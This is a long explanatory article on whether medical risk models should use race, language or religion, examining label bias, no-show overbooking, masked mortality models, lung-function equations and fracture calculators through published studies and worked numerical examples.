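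Those averages come from the model with race, so they are accurate only if that model is, as Landy and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with actual deaths is a more independent check. For African Americans, it includes 98 lung cancer deaths and favours the model with race. There were 31 deaths among Hispanic Americans and four among Asian Americans, too few to show which version is more accurate. The fall in African American eligibility is therefore much better supported than the rises in the other two groups.

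Keeping race in the model also excludes some African Americans who fall short of the 16.2-day threshold only because the model predicts they will die sooner of other causes, a prediction that partly reflects poor access to care. The researchers therefore keep race but calculate each minority patient's life expectancy twice, once with the patient's own race and once with "White" in its place. They still use the patient's own race to calculate lung cancer risk, and they base eligibility on the higher of the two results. This made 138,473 more African Americans eligible, an increase of 13%, and nobody lost eligibility. The people added would gain 15.5 days on average, slightly below the threshold. The online version of the model now uses this method.

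The effect depends on where the substitution is made. If "White" also replaced the patient's race in the lung cancer part, the predicted cancer risk of African Americans would fall and no additional African Americans would qualify. The change would instead add 270,941 Hispanic and Asian Americans, who would gain less than 14 days on average.

The remedy deliberately uses a life expectancy above the model's best estimate for fairness, and it works only if the clinic knows the patient's race. The claim that nobody is made worse off holds only if the supply of scans can grow with demand, because if the number were fixed, each person added would take someone else's place.

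### When other inputs are less reliable for one group

A marker can also improve predictions by showing how reliable the other inputs are. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined family history of bowel cancer, a standard risk factor for the disease, among 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Over ten years, 1.5% of Black and 1.3% of White participants developed bowel cancer. Yet Black participants were less likely to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say that they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Some probably had relatives with the disease without knowing it.

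Among White participants, a reported family history raised the odds of bowel cancer by a factor of 1.74 (1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants the factor was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so a reported history had no detectable predictive value. A model without race as an input must use one factor for everyone, which was 1.26 here. It also treats the absence of a family history as equally strong evidence of lower risk in both groups. With race as an input, the model's factor was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. It also gave Black participants with no reported history 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants.

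The AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. But if a screening programme invited the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 74.4% of those invited would be Black under the new model, compared with 66.1% under the masked one.

Incomplete family histories probably explain only part of these results. Suppose that a tenth of the Black participants with no reported history actually had one, and that it raised their odds by the same factor of 1.74. The average odds among those with no reported history would then be about 7% higher, far short of the 38% in the model. The factor for a reported history would fall only to about 1.6, not to 0.98. Mistaken reports of cancer in the family or chance could lower it further. Zink and colleagues expect differences in screening, access to care and environment to contribute to the higher odds. They added race both as a general adjustment and as a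 correction for family history, so the increase from 66.1% to 74.4% reflects both.

### Why surgeons and bone specialists kept race

Many medical societies have removed race from their formulas despite the possible loss of accuracy. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 they had done so for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies, one responsible for thoracic surgery calculators and the other for a fracture calculator, had refused, judging that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups.

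The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) uses risk models to advise patients and to measure performance. In a letter to Congress, STS (2020) argued that its calculators make surgeons and hospitals more willing to treat high-risk patients, which reduces disparities. *EuroSCORE II*, a review of a European surgical risk score, cites a study in which Black patients were 1.5 times as likely as other patients to die soon after coronary bypass surgery. A calculator without race might miss this gap. Suppose that 2% of other patients die and that no other input explains the difference. If an average surgeon operated on 200 Black patients, six would die, but a calculator without race would predict four deaths. The surgeon's record would look 50% worse than expected, which is a reason to turn such patients away.

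But the same adjustment can hide poor care. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Peri-and Post-operative Cardiac Surgery* attributes the worse results of Black and Hispanic patients partly to hospital quality, clinical practices and socioeconomic status, and finds that a significant part remains unexplained. If Black patients die more often because their hospitals are worse, a risk calculator that includes race will count some of those deaths as expected. The hospital's score will then look better than it should, even though the patient still gets a more accurate estimate.

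Leaving race out of a fracture model overestimates risk for Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans, who break bones less often than White Americans. FRAX is a calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a major fracture caused by weak bones. *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care* (Kanis, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) sets out the International Osteoporosis Foundation's position. In the US version, a Black woman's estimated risk is 0.43 times that of a White woman with the same answers. The factor is 0.50 for Asian women and 0.53 for Hispanic women. Race affects the result at least as much as a previous fracture does, and more than sex does. Kanis and colleagues argue that without race in the model, many women from these groups would take bone drugs they did not need and risk side effects.

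*The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force*, also from 2024, reached the opposite conclusion. It accepted that fracture rates differ, but found little research on how well FRAX performs in diverse groups and called for new calculators without race. In the meantime, it suggested that doctors give Asian, Black and Hispanic patients a range of risk instead of a single figure. ASBMR itself said that the calculator's data came mainly from older White women and might obscure risk in other groups. Unlike the foundation, which was worried about overtreatment, ASBMR was worried about undertreatment.

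ReachMD's *Evaluating the Impact of a Race-Neutral US FRAX Model* (2025) describes an analysis in which removing race raised the share of Black women whose FRAX result qualified them for treatment from 1.9% to 5.2%, and lowered the share of White women from 18.4% to 14.9%. Many of these changes became smaller when the analysis included bone density and previous fractures, which can qualify a patient by themselves.

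On accuracy alone, the foundation has the better case. Kanis and colleagues point out that in the task force's own review, with race in the model, the ratio of observed to predicted hip fractures was similar in all groups, mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Removing a factor of 0.43 would almost certainly make those ratios less similar. They also cite nearly equal AUCs for Black and White patients, but these have little bearing on the dispute. Multiplying every Black patient's risk by the same number does not change how the model ranks Black patients among themselves, so the AUC within that group would be the same without the factor.

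### The worry about biology

Some people object to including race in a formula because doctors and patients may mistake the race coefficient for a biological fact. According to *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the developers of PREVENT, the American heart-risk formula, left race out for this reason. They instead offered an optional deprivation score based on the patient's postcode.

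The worry is justified in the case of kidney function. The old formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that this made their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

The cocaine and methamphetamine study nevertheless kept race in its model. Over three years, 35.9% of its Black patients and 20.7% of its White patients had a cardiovascular event. The other inputs must have explained most of that gap, because the odds ratio for Black patients was only 1.12 after accounting for them. The study estimated that removing race would understate an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. That is slightly too high, since an odds ratio of 1.12 can change a probability by at most 2.8 points. A large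 difference between groups therefore does not by itself show that a model needs the marker.

Kanis and colleagues answer the biological objection by saying that a predictor needs to be associated with the outcome but doesn't need to cause it. Their example is alcohol intake, which people tend to understate, but consistently enough for their answers to predict fractures. A research team whose work TechTarget reported is stricter, saying that developers should avoid race or, if they use it, explain what it is a proxy for and why. Requiring that explanation would have exposed the weakness of the muscle conjecture, but it would not rule out a variable like Zink and colleagues', which has a stated purpose.

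Leaving race out can also involve an assumption about causes. Adibi and Sadatsafavi studied the formula that now defines normal lung function regardless of race. They calculated that using it amounts to assuming that social and environmental conditions caused 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and White Americans. They cite an empirical estimate of 26.3% for that share.

Patients seem less troubled by race in formulas than many professionals are. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor, but only 47.1% with a postcode. The categories were a bigger problem, since between 22.1% and 42.9% of respondents, depending on the formula, did not see themselves in any of the options.

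### From race to language and religion

None of these studies measured how much accuracy a model loses without language or religion. The arithmetic of the opening example applies to any marker, but the size of the loss depends on how much the groups still differ after the model accounts for its other inputs. That difference may often be small for language, judging by the surgical studies of limited English and mortality. For religion, the answer to a direct question, such as whether a patient would refuse blood, is often a better predictor than the patient's recorded religion.

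The argument about unreliable inputs probably carries over best to language. A patient who gives a medical history without an interpreter may leave out an illness or a relative's cancer, so "none recorded" is less reassuring than it would be for an English speaker. A model with the language field could allow for this, but a hospital could do better by taking the history again with an interpreter, which would also benefit the patient directly.

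Small groups are an even greater problem for language than for race. If a hospital has 40 Tamil speakers whose true risk of a complication is 20%, it should expect eight complications, but by chance it could easily see as few as three (8%) or as many as 13 (33%). Developers can get larger numbers by combining all languages other than English, but that can hide differences between languages, as it did in the hip-fracture study. Using estimates from elsewhere is also risky. IOF (2024) warns that even the American ratios between racial groups do not apply in other countries.

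The opening example assumed that the language field was always correct. Kanis and colleagues defend imperfect predictors only if staff record them in the same way when a model is built and when it is used, and the Toronto audits found large differences between hospitals. If the field identified only 69% of the 1,000 minority-language patients, as it did at the three community hospitals, the other 310 would be recorded as English speakers and would get a predicted risk of about 9% and no follow-up. The hospital would then reach 138 of the 200 minority-language patients who were going to have a complication. If the field identified 12%, as it did at one of the academic hospitals, the hospital would reach 24.

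## How past unequal treatment becomes a prediction

The imaginary hospital that deleted its language field lost useful information, because complications really were more common among its minority-language patients. The argument for deleting such a field starts from records that are wrong more often for one group than for another.

Suppose a second hospital wants to find patients with depression, so it trains a model on past records to predict whether a doctor will diagnose depression within a year. Half of its patients speak the majority language and half speak another, and 20% of each group have depression. Doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in the first group but 60% in the second, perhaps because many of those patients describe their symptoms without an interpreter. The numbers are again invented, and nothing else in the records helps to predict depression.

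In each group of 1,000 patients, 200 have depression. Doctors missed it in 20 of them in the first group and 80 in the second, so the label counts those patients as healthy. This is label bias, an error in the label that is larger or more frequent for one group than for another. A model with the language field learns a negative coefficient for the second group's minority language, and predicts a risk of 18% for the first group and 12% for the second. If the hospital offers a psychologist's assessment to everyone with a predicted risk above 14%, it invites all of the first group and none of the second.

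The usual checks make this model look good because they measure how well it predicts diagnoses rather than depression itself. Doctors diagnosed depression in 18% of one group and 12% of the other, exactly as the model predicted, so calibration is perfect in both. Deleting the language field lowers the AUC for diagnoses from 0.56 to 0.50. For depression itself, the AUC is 0.50 with or without the field, because depression is equally common in the two groups.

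The masked model predicts 15% for everyone, so the hospital invites both groups. Its predictions are still 5 percentage points too low for every patient. With the language field, the predictions are 2 points too low for the first group and 8 points too low for the second. The average squared error is 25 without the field and 34 with it.

The assessments also create new records. Suppose the psychologists recognise every case they see. If the model uses the language field, the diagnosis rate in the first group rises to 20% while the second group stays at 12%, so a model retrained on the new records learns a gap of 8 points instead of 6. This is a feedback loop, in which a prediction changes care in a way that later seems to confirm it. If the model doesn't use the field, the psychologists see both groups, both rates rise to 20%, and the label bias disappears.

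That good result depends on the threshold. If the hospital invited only patients above 16%, it would invite no one under the masked model. The first group would lose its assessments with no benefit to the second.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Many developers give a model every available input, on the theory that informative inputs help and the rest do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this theory holds. It holds if the label is correct or its errors are random noise unrelated to the inputs. It can fail if the errors depend on an input, as they do on language in the depression example.

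Their condition compares patients who are alike on all the other inputs. Developers should leave out a feature if, among these patients, it is correlated with the label but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome, as language is in the example, or correlated with it in the opposite direction. In symbols, *Y* is the true outcome, *Y*′ the label, *Z* the feature and *X* the other inputs. The condition is that Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) is on average zero, or has the opposite sign to Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*). A model without *Z* then has a smaller mean squared error in predicting *Y*, provided that the model with *Z* adds a fixed amount to its prediction for each unit of *Z*.

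Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a common way for a predictor to have opposite signs for arrest and for crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Living in that neighbourhood therefore raises the predicted chance of an arrest when it should lower the predicted chance of a crime.

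The same reasoning should apply to medicine. If two patients have the same number of recorded illnesses and one belongs to a group that doctors test less, that patient probably has more undiagnosed illness but will also tend to get fewer new diagnoses next year. The group marker is informative whichever label the model is trained on. A model trained on diagnoses would use it to lower the sicker patient's score, while the same model trained on a correct label would use it to raise that score.

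The condition is enough to justify removal, but removal can help in other cases too. When a yes-or-no marker is the only input, the equation behind the condition simplifies, and adding the marker changes the mean squared error by *s*(1 − *s*) × *g*(*g* − 2*t*), where *g* is the gap between the two groups in the label, *t* is the true gap, and *s* is the share of patients in one group. The marker reduces the error only if the true gap has the same direction as the gap in the label and is more than half as large. In the depression example, *g* is 6 points and *t* is zero, so adding the marker increases the error by 9, from 25 to 34.

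Now suppose that 35% of the minority-language group and 20% of the majority have depression. With the same rates of diagnosis as before, doctors record it in 21% of the minority and 18% of the majority. The label is just as biased, but the language field now moves the predictions in the right direction, though not nearly far enough. Deleting the field would lower the minority's predicted risk from 21% to 19.5%, further from the true 35%. Proof that a label is biased against a group is therefore not enough to justify deleting the marker.

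Developers can calculate the recorded gap from their own data, but usually not the true one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues stress that the decision whether to include a feature often rests on assumptions nobody can verify. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model on but large enough to compare models with and without the feature. If that is impossible, developers can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions and see whether the decision changes.

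### A biased label without race among the inputs

The best-known medical case of label bias involved an algorithm that did not use race. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial product that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the algorithm's inputs included diagnoses, procedures, medications, insurance type, detailed costs and demographic data other than race.

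The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, and the health systems treated that as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick White patients. The health systems automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

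Removing race from the inputs could not have prevented this bias, because race was never an input. The inputs did include past costs, and low spending in one year predicts low spending in the next. A different label helped. Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with health. On one measure, the new label removed more than four-fifths of the bias.

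Later work supports changing the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a metric meant to help developers spot such problems before they choose a label. Among patients with the highest predicted total costs, the metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the researchers instead selected patients by predicted chronic conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset publishers to flag labels at high risk of bias, and mentions cost as a stand-in for need.

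Sometimes cost is the only label a hospital has. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied this situation using a synthetic version of the same data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out age, sex, race and past spending. They counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the programme had, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients.

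This is good evidence that removing inputs can improve a model, but weak evidence about race in particular. Developers removed past spending at the same time, and that is the most obvious way for bias in the label to reach the score.

Obermeyer also co-wrote the bowel cancer study in which adding race compensated for less informative family histories. The two findings are compatible because the label in that study was whether a participant developed bowel cancer. That label is presumably a much better measure of disease than cost is of need, although unequal screening could bias it too.

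A marker can even help to correct a label. In the version of the depression example where the true rates are 35% and 20%, the hospital could re-examine a sample of patients from each group and find that its doctors diagnose 60% of cases in the first group and 90% in the second. Dividing the predicted risks by those shares gives the true rates (21/0.6 = 35% and 18/0.9 = 20%). The hospital needs the language field both to measure the two shares and to apply the right one to each patient. Without the field, it could correct only the average and would predict 27.5% for everyone.

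### Missed appointments and double booking

Unequal treatment can also affect a prediction even when the label is correct. A patient recorded as a no-show did miss the appointment, but may have had no transport, childcare or sick leave. Whether a model should use that pattern depends heavily on what the clinic does with the prediction.

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, includes a model for predicting no-shows in its software. Clinics can use it for targeted overbooking, which means giving a second patient the same slot as someone who will probably not come. This fills appointments that would otherwise go unused, but if both patients arrive, the doctor has to see two people in the time meant for one.

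Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco described their review of the model in *Discrimination by artificial intelligence in a commercial electronic health record* (Health Affairs, January 2020). They found ethnicity, financial class and body mass index among the inputs, according to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* in Becker's Hospital Review. They warned that overbooking on this basis could systematically divert care from people who were already marginalised. Becker's gives only examples of the inputs, and religion and language are not among them.

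The team rebuilt the model without any personal characteristics and was still not satisfied. In *Hidden in the Data*, an episode of the medical podcast The DEI Shift, Murray explained that a prediction based only on past no-shows still reflects who had transport, childcare and sick leave. A patient who overcomes these obstacles and arrives on time may then have to share the appointment with another patient, although she may need it most.

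UCSF therefore launched a revised model in 12 clinics and allowed them to use its predictions only for measures that help the patient. Becker's Hospital Review reports that no-show rates fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. This is only modest evidence that the measures worked, because a comparison with the previous year cannot rule out other causes. The ethical argument for the change does not depend on this figure, because an unnecessary double booking is far worse for a patient than an unnecessary reminder.

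Epic later removed race and sex from its model because of concerns about harm to marginalised groups, according to *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV* (Mason, Friedman and colleagues, 2023). Murray's objection also applies to this second version, whose 22 inputs still include the patient's past no-show rate, number of cancelled appointments and zip code.

### Who waits

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) measured the harm from overbooking at a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, as Jercich reported for Healthcare IT News. With the best existing scheduling methods, Black patients waited about 30% longer than others.

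Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, use a small example to show how predicting missed appointments can make Black patients wait longer. A clinic has four half-hour slots and five patients. The schedule is most efficient if the two patients least likely to come share a slot and the next least likely comes straight after them. If both patients in the shared slot arrive, one waits half an hour and the delay carries over to the third patient. The patients most likely to come get the slots with little or no waiting. If Black patients have higher predicted risks of not coming, they will more often be in the shared slot or the one after it.

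The researchers compared several remedies. They judged each schedule by its cost, which combines patients' waiting time with the doctor's idle time and overtime.

| Method | Extra waiting time for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard overbooking with individual predictions | About 30% | None |
| Same predicted risk for every patient | None | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic inputs | 10% | 4% |
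| Scheduler protects the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Scheduler protects the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Removing socio-economic inputs such as zip code, marital status and employment eliminated about two-thirds of the gap. The rest remained because a patient's history of no-shows is correlated with race. The last method did best on both counts, apart from the small loss of efficiency. It leaves the predictions unchanged. It uses race only in scheduling, to minimise the waiting time of the group that would otherwise wait longest, so a clinic that had deleted race from its records could not use it.

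These results come from one clinic's data and from simulations, so the percentages may well differ elsewhere. The method also requires clinics to openly take race into account when scheduling, which some clinics will refuse to do. Samorani and colleagues answer that the standard schedule already penalises Black patients for social and economic disadvantages they did not choose.

Long waits could also make the original prediction come true. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, a summary of the same research, suggests that a bad experience may make patients less engaged and more likely to miss appointments. Their predicted risk would then rise, putting them back in the shared slots. This is a plausible hypothesis, but testing it would require following the same patients over several appointments.

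Language can enter such models in the same way. The Marshfield Clinic, a rural health system in Wisconsin, built a no-show model whose inputs include spoken language and ethnicity. Shour, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained and tested it on 1.26 million appointments and reported an AUC of 0.83 in *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors*. Previous no-shows were the strongest predictor.

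Even with that AUC, only 18% of the appointments the model flagged were actually missed, because no-shows were rare (6%). The clinic adds one extra patient for every six flagged appointments on a doctor's list. On average, about one of those six patients will miss the appointment. But if patients miss appointments independently of each other, all six will come about 30% of the time, and the doctor will have one patient too many. The extra booking goes onto the doctor's list for the day, so patients the model did not flag may also be delayed.

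### The same error under a different action

*External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of Epic's no-show model on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in Texas. The model ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.58. It predicted almost exactly the right number of no-shows overall, but only 86 for every 100 that occurred among Black patients and 127 for every 100 in a mixed group that included Asian and Native American patients.

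A clinic that overbooks would therefore double-book Black patients less often than if it went by their actual attendance. A clinic that phones high-risk patients to offer help would phone too few Black patients because of the same error. Agovi and colleagues, who had outreach in mind, warn that some racial and ethnic groups could miss out on it, depending on the threshold. The model was more useful than contacting everyone or no one only at some thresholds between 20% and 30%.

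Outreach can reduce missed appointments. In Cleveland, the MetroHealth hospital system used a model that did not include race or ethnicity as inputs to find patients with at least a 15% risk of missing an appointment. Staff phoned a random selection of these patients and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who mentioned an obstacle. Black patients who got a call had a no-show rate 36% lower than Black patients who did not, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) adds that text reminders alone had not been enough, because access to technology varies widely across the city.

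However, *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* still proposes using Epic's score to overbook endoscopy sessions, as well as to decide which patients need reminders or help with transport.

If a clinic uses the score only to offer help, the case for removing race is weaker, and a more accurate model could benefit the patients it flags. Mason and colleagues make this argument for people with HIV. Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.63 for their HIV appointments, while the researchers' own model, whose inputs included race, sex and HIV test results, reached 0.78. They credit the demographic inputs with part of the gain, but they also trained their model on patients from their own clinic, which would probably have improved it even without those inputs. The inputs they single out as important include the test results, how far ahead the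 patient had booked, and female sex, but not race.

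## What happens when the marker fields are deleted

In 2018, NYU Langone Health in New York built a model to identify newly admitted patients likely to die soon, so that doctors could offer them supportive care and discuss their wishes in time. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model* (Major and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) describes the model and a masked version trained without race, ethnicity, religion and preferred language. The study provides rare direct evidence on language and religion, but it cannot separate the effects of the four fields because it removed them all at once.

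The model predicts whether a patient will die or enter hospice care within 60 days of admission. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether someone had more than 20 diagnosis codes in the past month. The trees differ because each is trained on a random part of the data. The model has 9,614 inputs, most of them counts of diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory tests and visits over the previous year.

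Major and Aphinyanaphongs trained the model on admissions from 2015 and 2016 and tested it on 46,458 admissions from 2017. Two of the three hospitals are in Manhattan. The third, in Brooklyn, joined the electronic record system only in August 2016, so it supplied 10% of the training admissions but 38% of the test admissions.

The researchers removed religion and language as likely proxies for race and ethnicity, but kept age and sex because it would be impractical to model death without them.

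| | Full model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all test patients (95% confidence interval) | 0.872 (0.861–0.882) | 0.882 (0.867–0.898) |
| AUC, Brooklyn | 0.838 | 0.846 |
| AUC, Manhattan | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| Patients flagged | 72 | 48 |
| Flagged in Brooklyn | 13 (18%) | 9 (19%) |
| Flagged women | 36 (50%) | 19 (40%) |
| Flagged White patients | 40 (56%) | 23 (48%) |
| Flagged Asian patients | 15 (21%) | 14 (29%) |
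| Flagged Black patients | 5 (7%) | 3 (6%) |
| Flagged Hispanic patients | 2 (3%) | 0 |

The AUC rose slightly after the marker fields were deleted, but the intervals overlap, so the deletion did no detectable harm to the overall ranking. This is unsurprising, since many of the model's inputs carry similar information. Even when the researchers withheld all past diagnoses from the full model, its AUC fell only to 0.858.

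The error rates are less reassuring. To have enough patients to compare, the researchers used a lower threshold, at which half of the flagged patients would die. The full model missed a larger share of deaths in Brooklyn than in Manhattan, and this gap appeared to widen in the masked model. The gaps in the false positive rate and in the death rate among unflagged patients also appeared to widen.

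Major and Aphinyanaphongs could not determine exactly how masking had this effect. They checked whether the masked model relied more on the remaining demographic inputs, such as smoking status, and found no consistent shift. Missing data may explain the effect, but they did not test this. Ethnicity was unknown for 95% of the Brooklyn test patients and 76% of those in Manhattan, so a blank entry weakly indicated which hospital a patient was in, and deleting the field removed that information.

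### Seventy-two patients or forty-eight

The hospital wanted to use the model at a positive predictive value (precision) of 75%, meaning that three of every four flagged patients would die or enter hospice within 60 days. At that level, the full model flagged 72 patients and the masked model flagged 48, with 31 on both lists. Deleting the marker fields therefore removed 41 patients from the list and added 17.

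At 75% precision, about 54 of the 72 patients and 36 of the 48 had the outcome, so the masked model found a third fewer patients with the outcome despite its higher AUC. The AUC is calculated from all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, and very few of those pairs involve the 0.2% of patients at the top of the list.

The numbers are too small to show that masking caused the loss. This near the top of the range, a few false positives can move the threshold considerably. Random forests also vary from one training run to the next, even with the same inputs. Retraining the full model several times and counting how many of the 72 patients reappeared would have been a useful control, but the researchers report no such test. The demographic changes are just as uncertain. The fall in the share of women from 50% to 40% could easily be chance, and the fall from two Hispanic patients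 to none is too small to support any conclusion. Brooklyn's 9 out of 48 is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 10% and 32%.

Still, the lists show that two models with nearly the same AUC can select largely different people, so a hospital that compared only the AUCs would miss this difference.

Both versions flagged too few patients in Brooklyn, which had about half of the deaths and hospice admissions within 60 days (833 of 1,657) but less than a fifth of the flagged patients. (These totals follow the main paper, because two rows appear to be swapped in the supplement.) This is partly because the model requires a medical history, and it gave no score to 34% of Brooklyn patients, compared with 17% in Manhattan.

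A separate threshold for Brooklyn might help more than deletion. Precision there was 92% at the common threshold of 0.355, and the researchers estimated that the hospital could lower the threshold to 0.295 and still meet its 75% precision target. During nine months of live use, the lower threshold would have flagged 55 Brooklyn patients instead of 10. However, the team collected outcomes only for patients above the common threshold, so nobody knows how many of the other 45 died. Even the common threshold missed the target in live use. Of the 77 flagged patients whose predictions came at a useful time, 50 (65%) died or entered hospice within 60 days.

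### What the lung equations assume

What replaces a deleted field is easier to trace in lung-function equations, which have only a few inputs, than in a model with 9,614. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 reference equations, GLI-2012, also used race and gave lower expected values for Black patients than for White patients. Their 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, leaves race out. Its developers weighted the data so that four racial groups counted equally.

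People often describe GLI-Global as making no assumption about how far social conditions affect the lungs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that it can't avoid one. Part of the gap between two groups may be a harmless difference in average lung size, and part may be damage from exposures such as pollution or dangerous work. A doctor would want to detect the damage but ignore the harmless difference. Where an equation sets "normal" therefore implies how much of the gap is damage:

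φ = (G − B) / (W − B)

Here, G is the value GLI-Global predicts, and B and W are the values GLI-2012 predicts for a Black and a White patient of the same age, sex and height. Suppose W is 3.5 litres, B is 3.0 and G is 3.31. Then φ is 0.31/0.5, or 62%. A Black patient who blows out 2.6 litres reaches 87% of the predicted value under GLI-2012 and 79% under GLI-Global.

The litres are invented, but 62% is the researchers' estimate of φ for Black Americans. Using data on 9,878 adults from a national health survey, they looked for the value of φ that best reproduced GLI-Global's scores. For Asian Americans it was 39%. Both figures result from giving the four groups equal weight, and nobody chose them directly. Keeping race also implies an assumption about φ. GLI-2012 corresponds to a φ of zero because it treats the whole gap as healthy, while applying the White standard to everyone corresponds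 to 100%.

This part of the argument is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The claim that 62% is too high is less certain. The much lower empirical estimate of 26.3% and the corresponding estimate of 6.6% for Asian Americans come from an earlier study by the same two researchers and others. That study used the same survey, and the true shares could be larger if the survey missed some exposures.

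Removing race from the equation also made the scores differ more by race. GLI-2012 scores do not correlate with race, because the equation compares each patient with their own group. Under GLI-Global, Black patients score lower on average. This helps them if a low score leads to a diagnosis, a higher place on a transplant list or disability payments, but a low score can also disqualify them from jobs such as firefighting. In 1978, American safety rules on cotton dust required a racial adjustment to stop employers from turning away Black applicants.

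An equation can predict patients' later health well and still be a poor definition of healthy lungs, so comparing predictions can't settle which equation is better. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show this with a deliberately absurd equation that expects the same volume of air from everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, its scores predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. It presumably did better because lung function declines with age and older people die sooner.

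Patients and specialists disagree about which equation to use. In the international survey of 994 adults, 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged ones. In a survey of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific version and 64% the race-averaged one.

### Alzheimer's models that did better without race

Deleting a marker field sometimes narrows a gap between groups without making predictions worse. Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis*, trained five kinds of neural network to predict when a person would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, then retrained each one without race.

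They measured accuracy by concordance, which resembles the AUC. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs in which the person diagnosed earlier had the higher predicted risk. The race gap is the highest concordance in any racial group minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Model | Concordance with race | Change without race | Race gap with race | Race gap without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
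| NLL | 86.52% | +0.11 | 17.3 | 9.1 |
| DeepHit | 86.23% | +0.13 | 18.9 | 10.3 |
| N-MTLR | 86.39% | +0.21 | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| RPS | 86.04% | 0 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| RPS+Rank | 86.06% | +0.01 | 16.2 | 11.8 |

Thrasher and colleagues call some of the gains in concordance considerable, but a gain of a fifth of a point is too small to matter to a patient. The fall in the race gap is more interesting, since the gap nearly halved in two models and shrank in two others. But each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 to 4.9 points. The fall of 3.6 points in the RPS model is barely larger than that model's variation between runs. In N-MTLR the gap did not shrink, so it must have come from the other inputs.

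The models probably didn't need race because they had much better information. Memory, orientation, age, judgement and an overall dementia score were the five most important inputs in every model, and most of these measure the disease directly. The participants came mainly from specialist research centres that assess them often. An ordinary hospital may have no memory test on file, so removing race from its model could have a different effect.

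The diagnostic label is also uncertain, because only an autopsy can confirm Alzheimer's disease. If doctors recognise the disease later in some groups, a smaller gap between groups in predicting diagnoses may not mean a smaller gap in predicting the disease itself.

### Dialysis centres without race in the formula

Medicare, the American public health insurer, rates dialysis centres partly by how many of their patients die. It divides each centre's deaths by the number a formula predicts for similar patients, so a ratio above 1 means more patients died than predicted. Race and ethnicity are among the many factors in the formula. But in July 2025, Medicare's parent agency stopped collecting them on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure.

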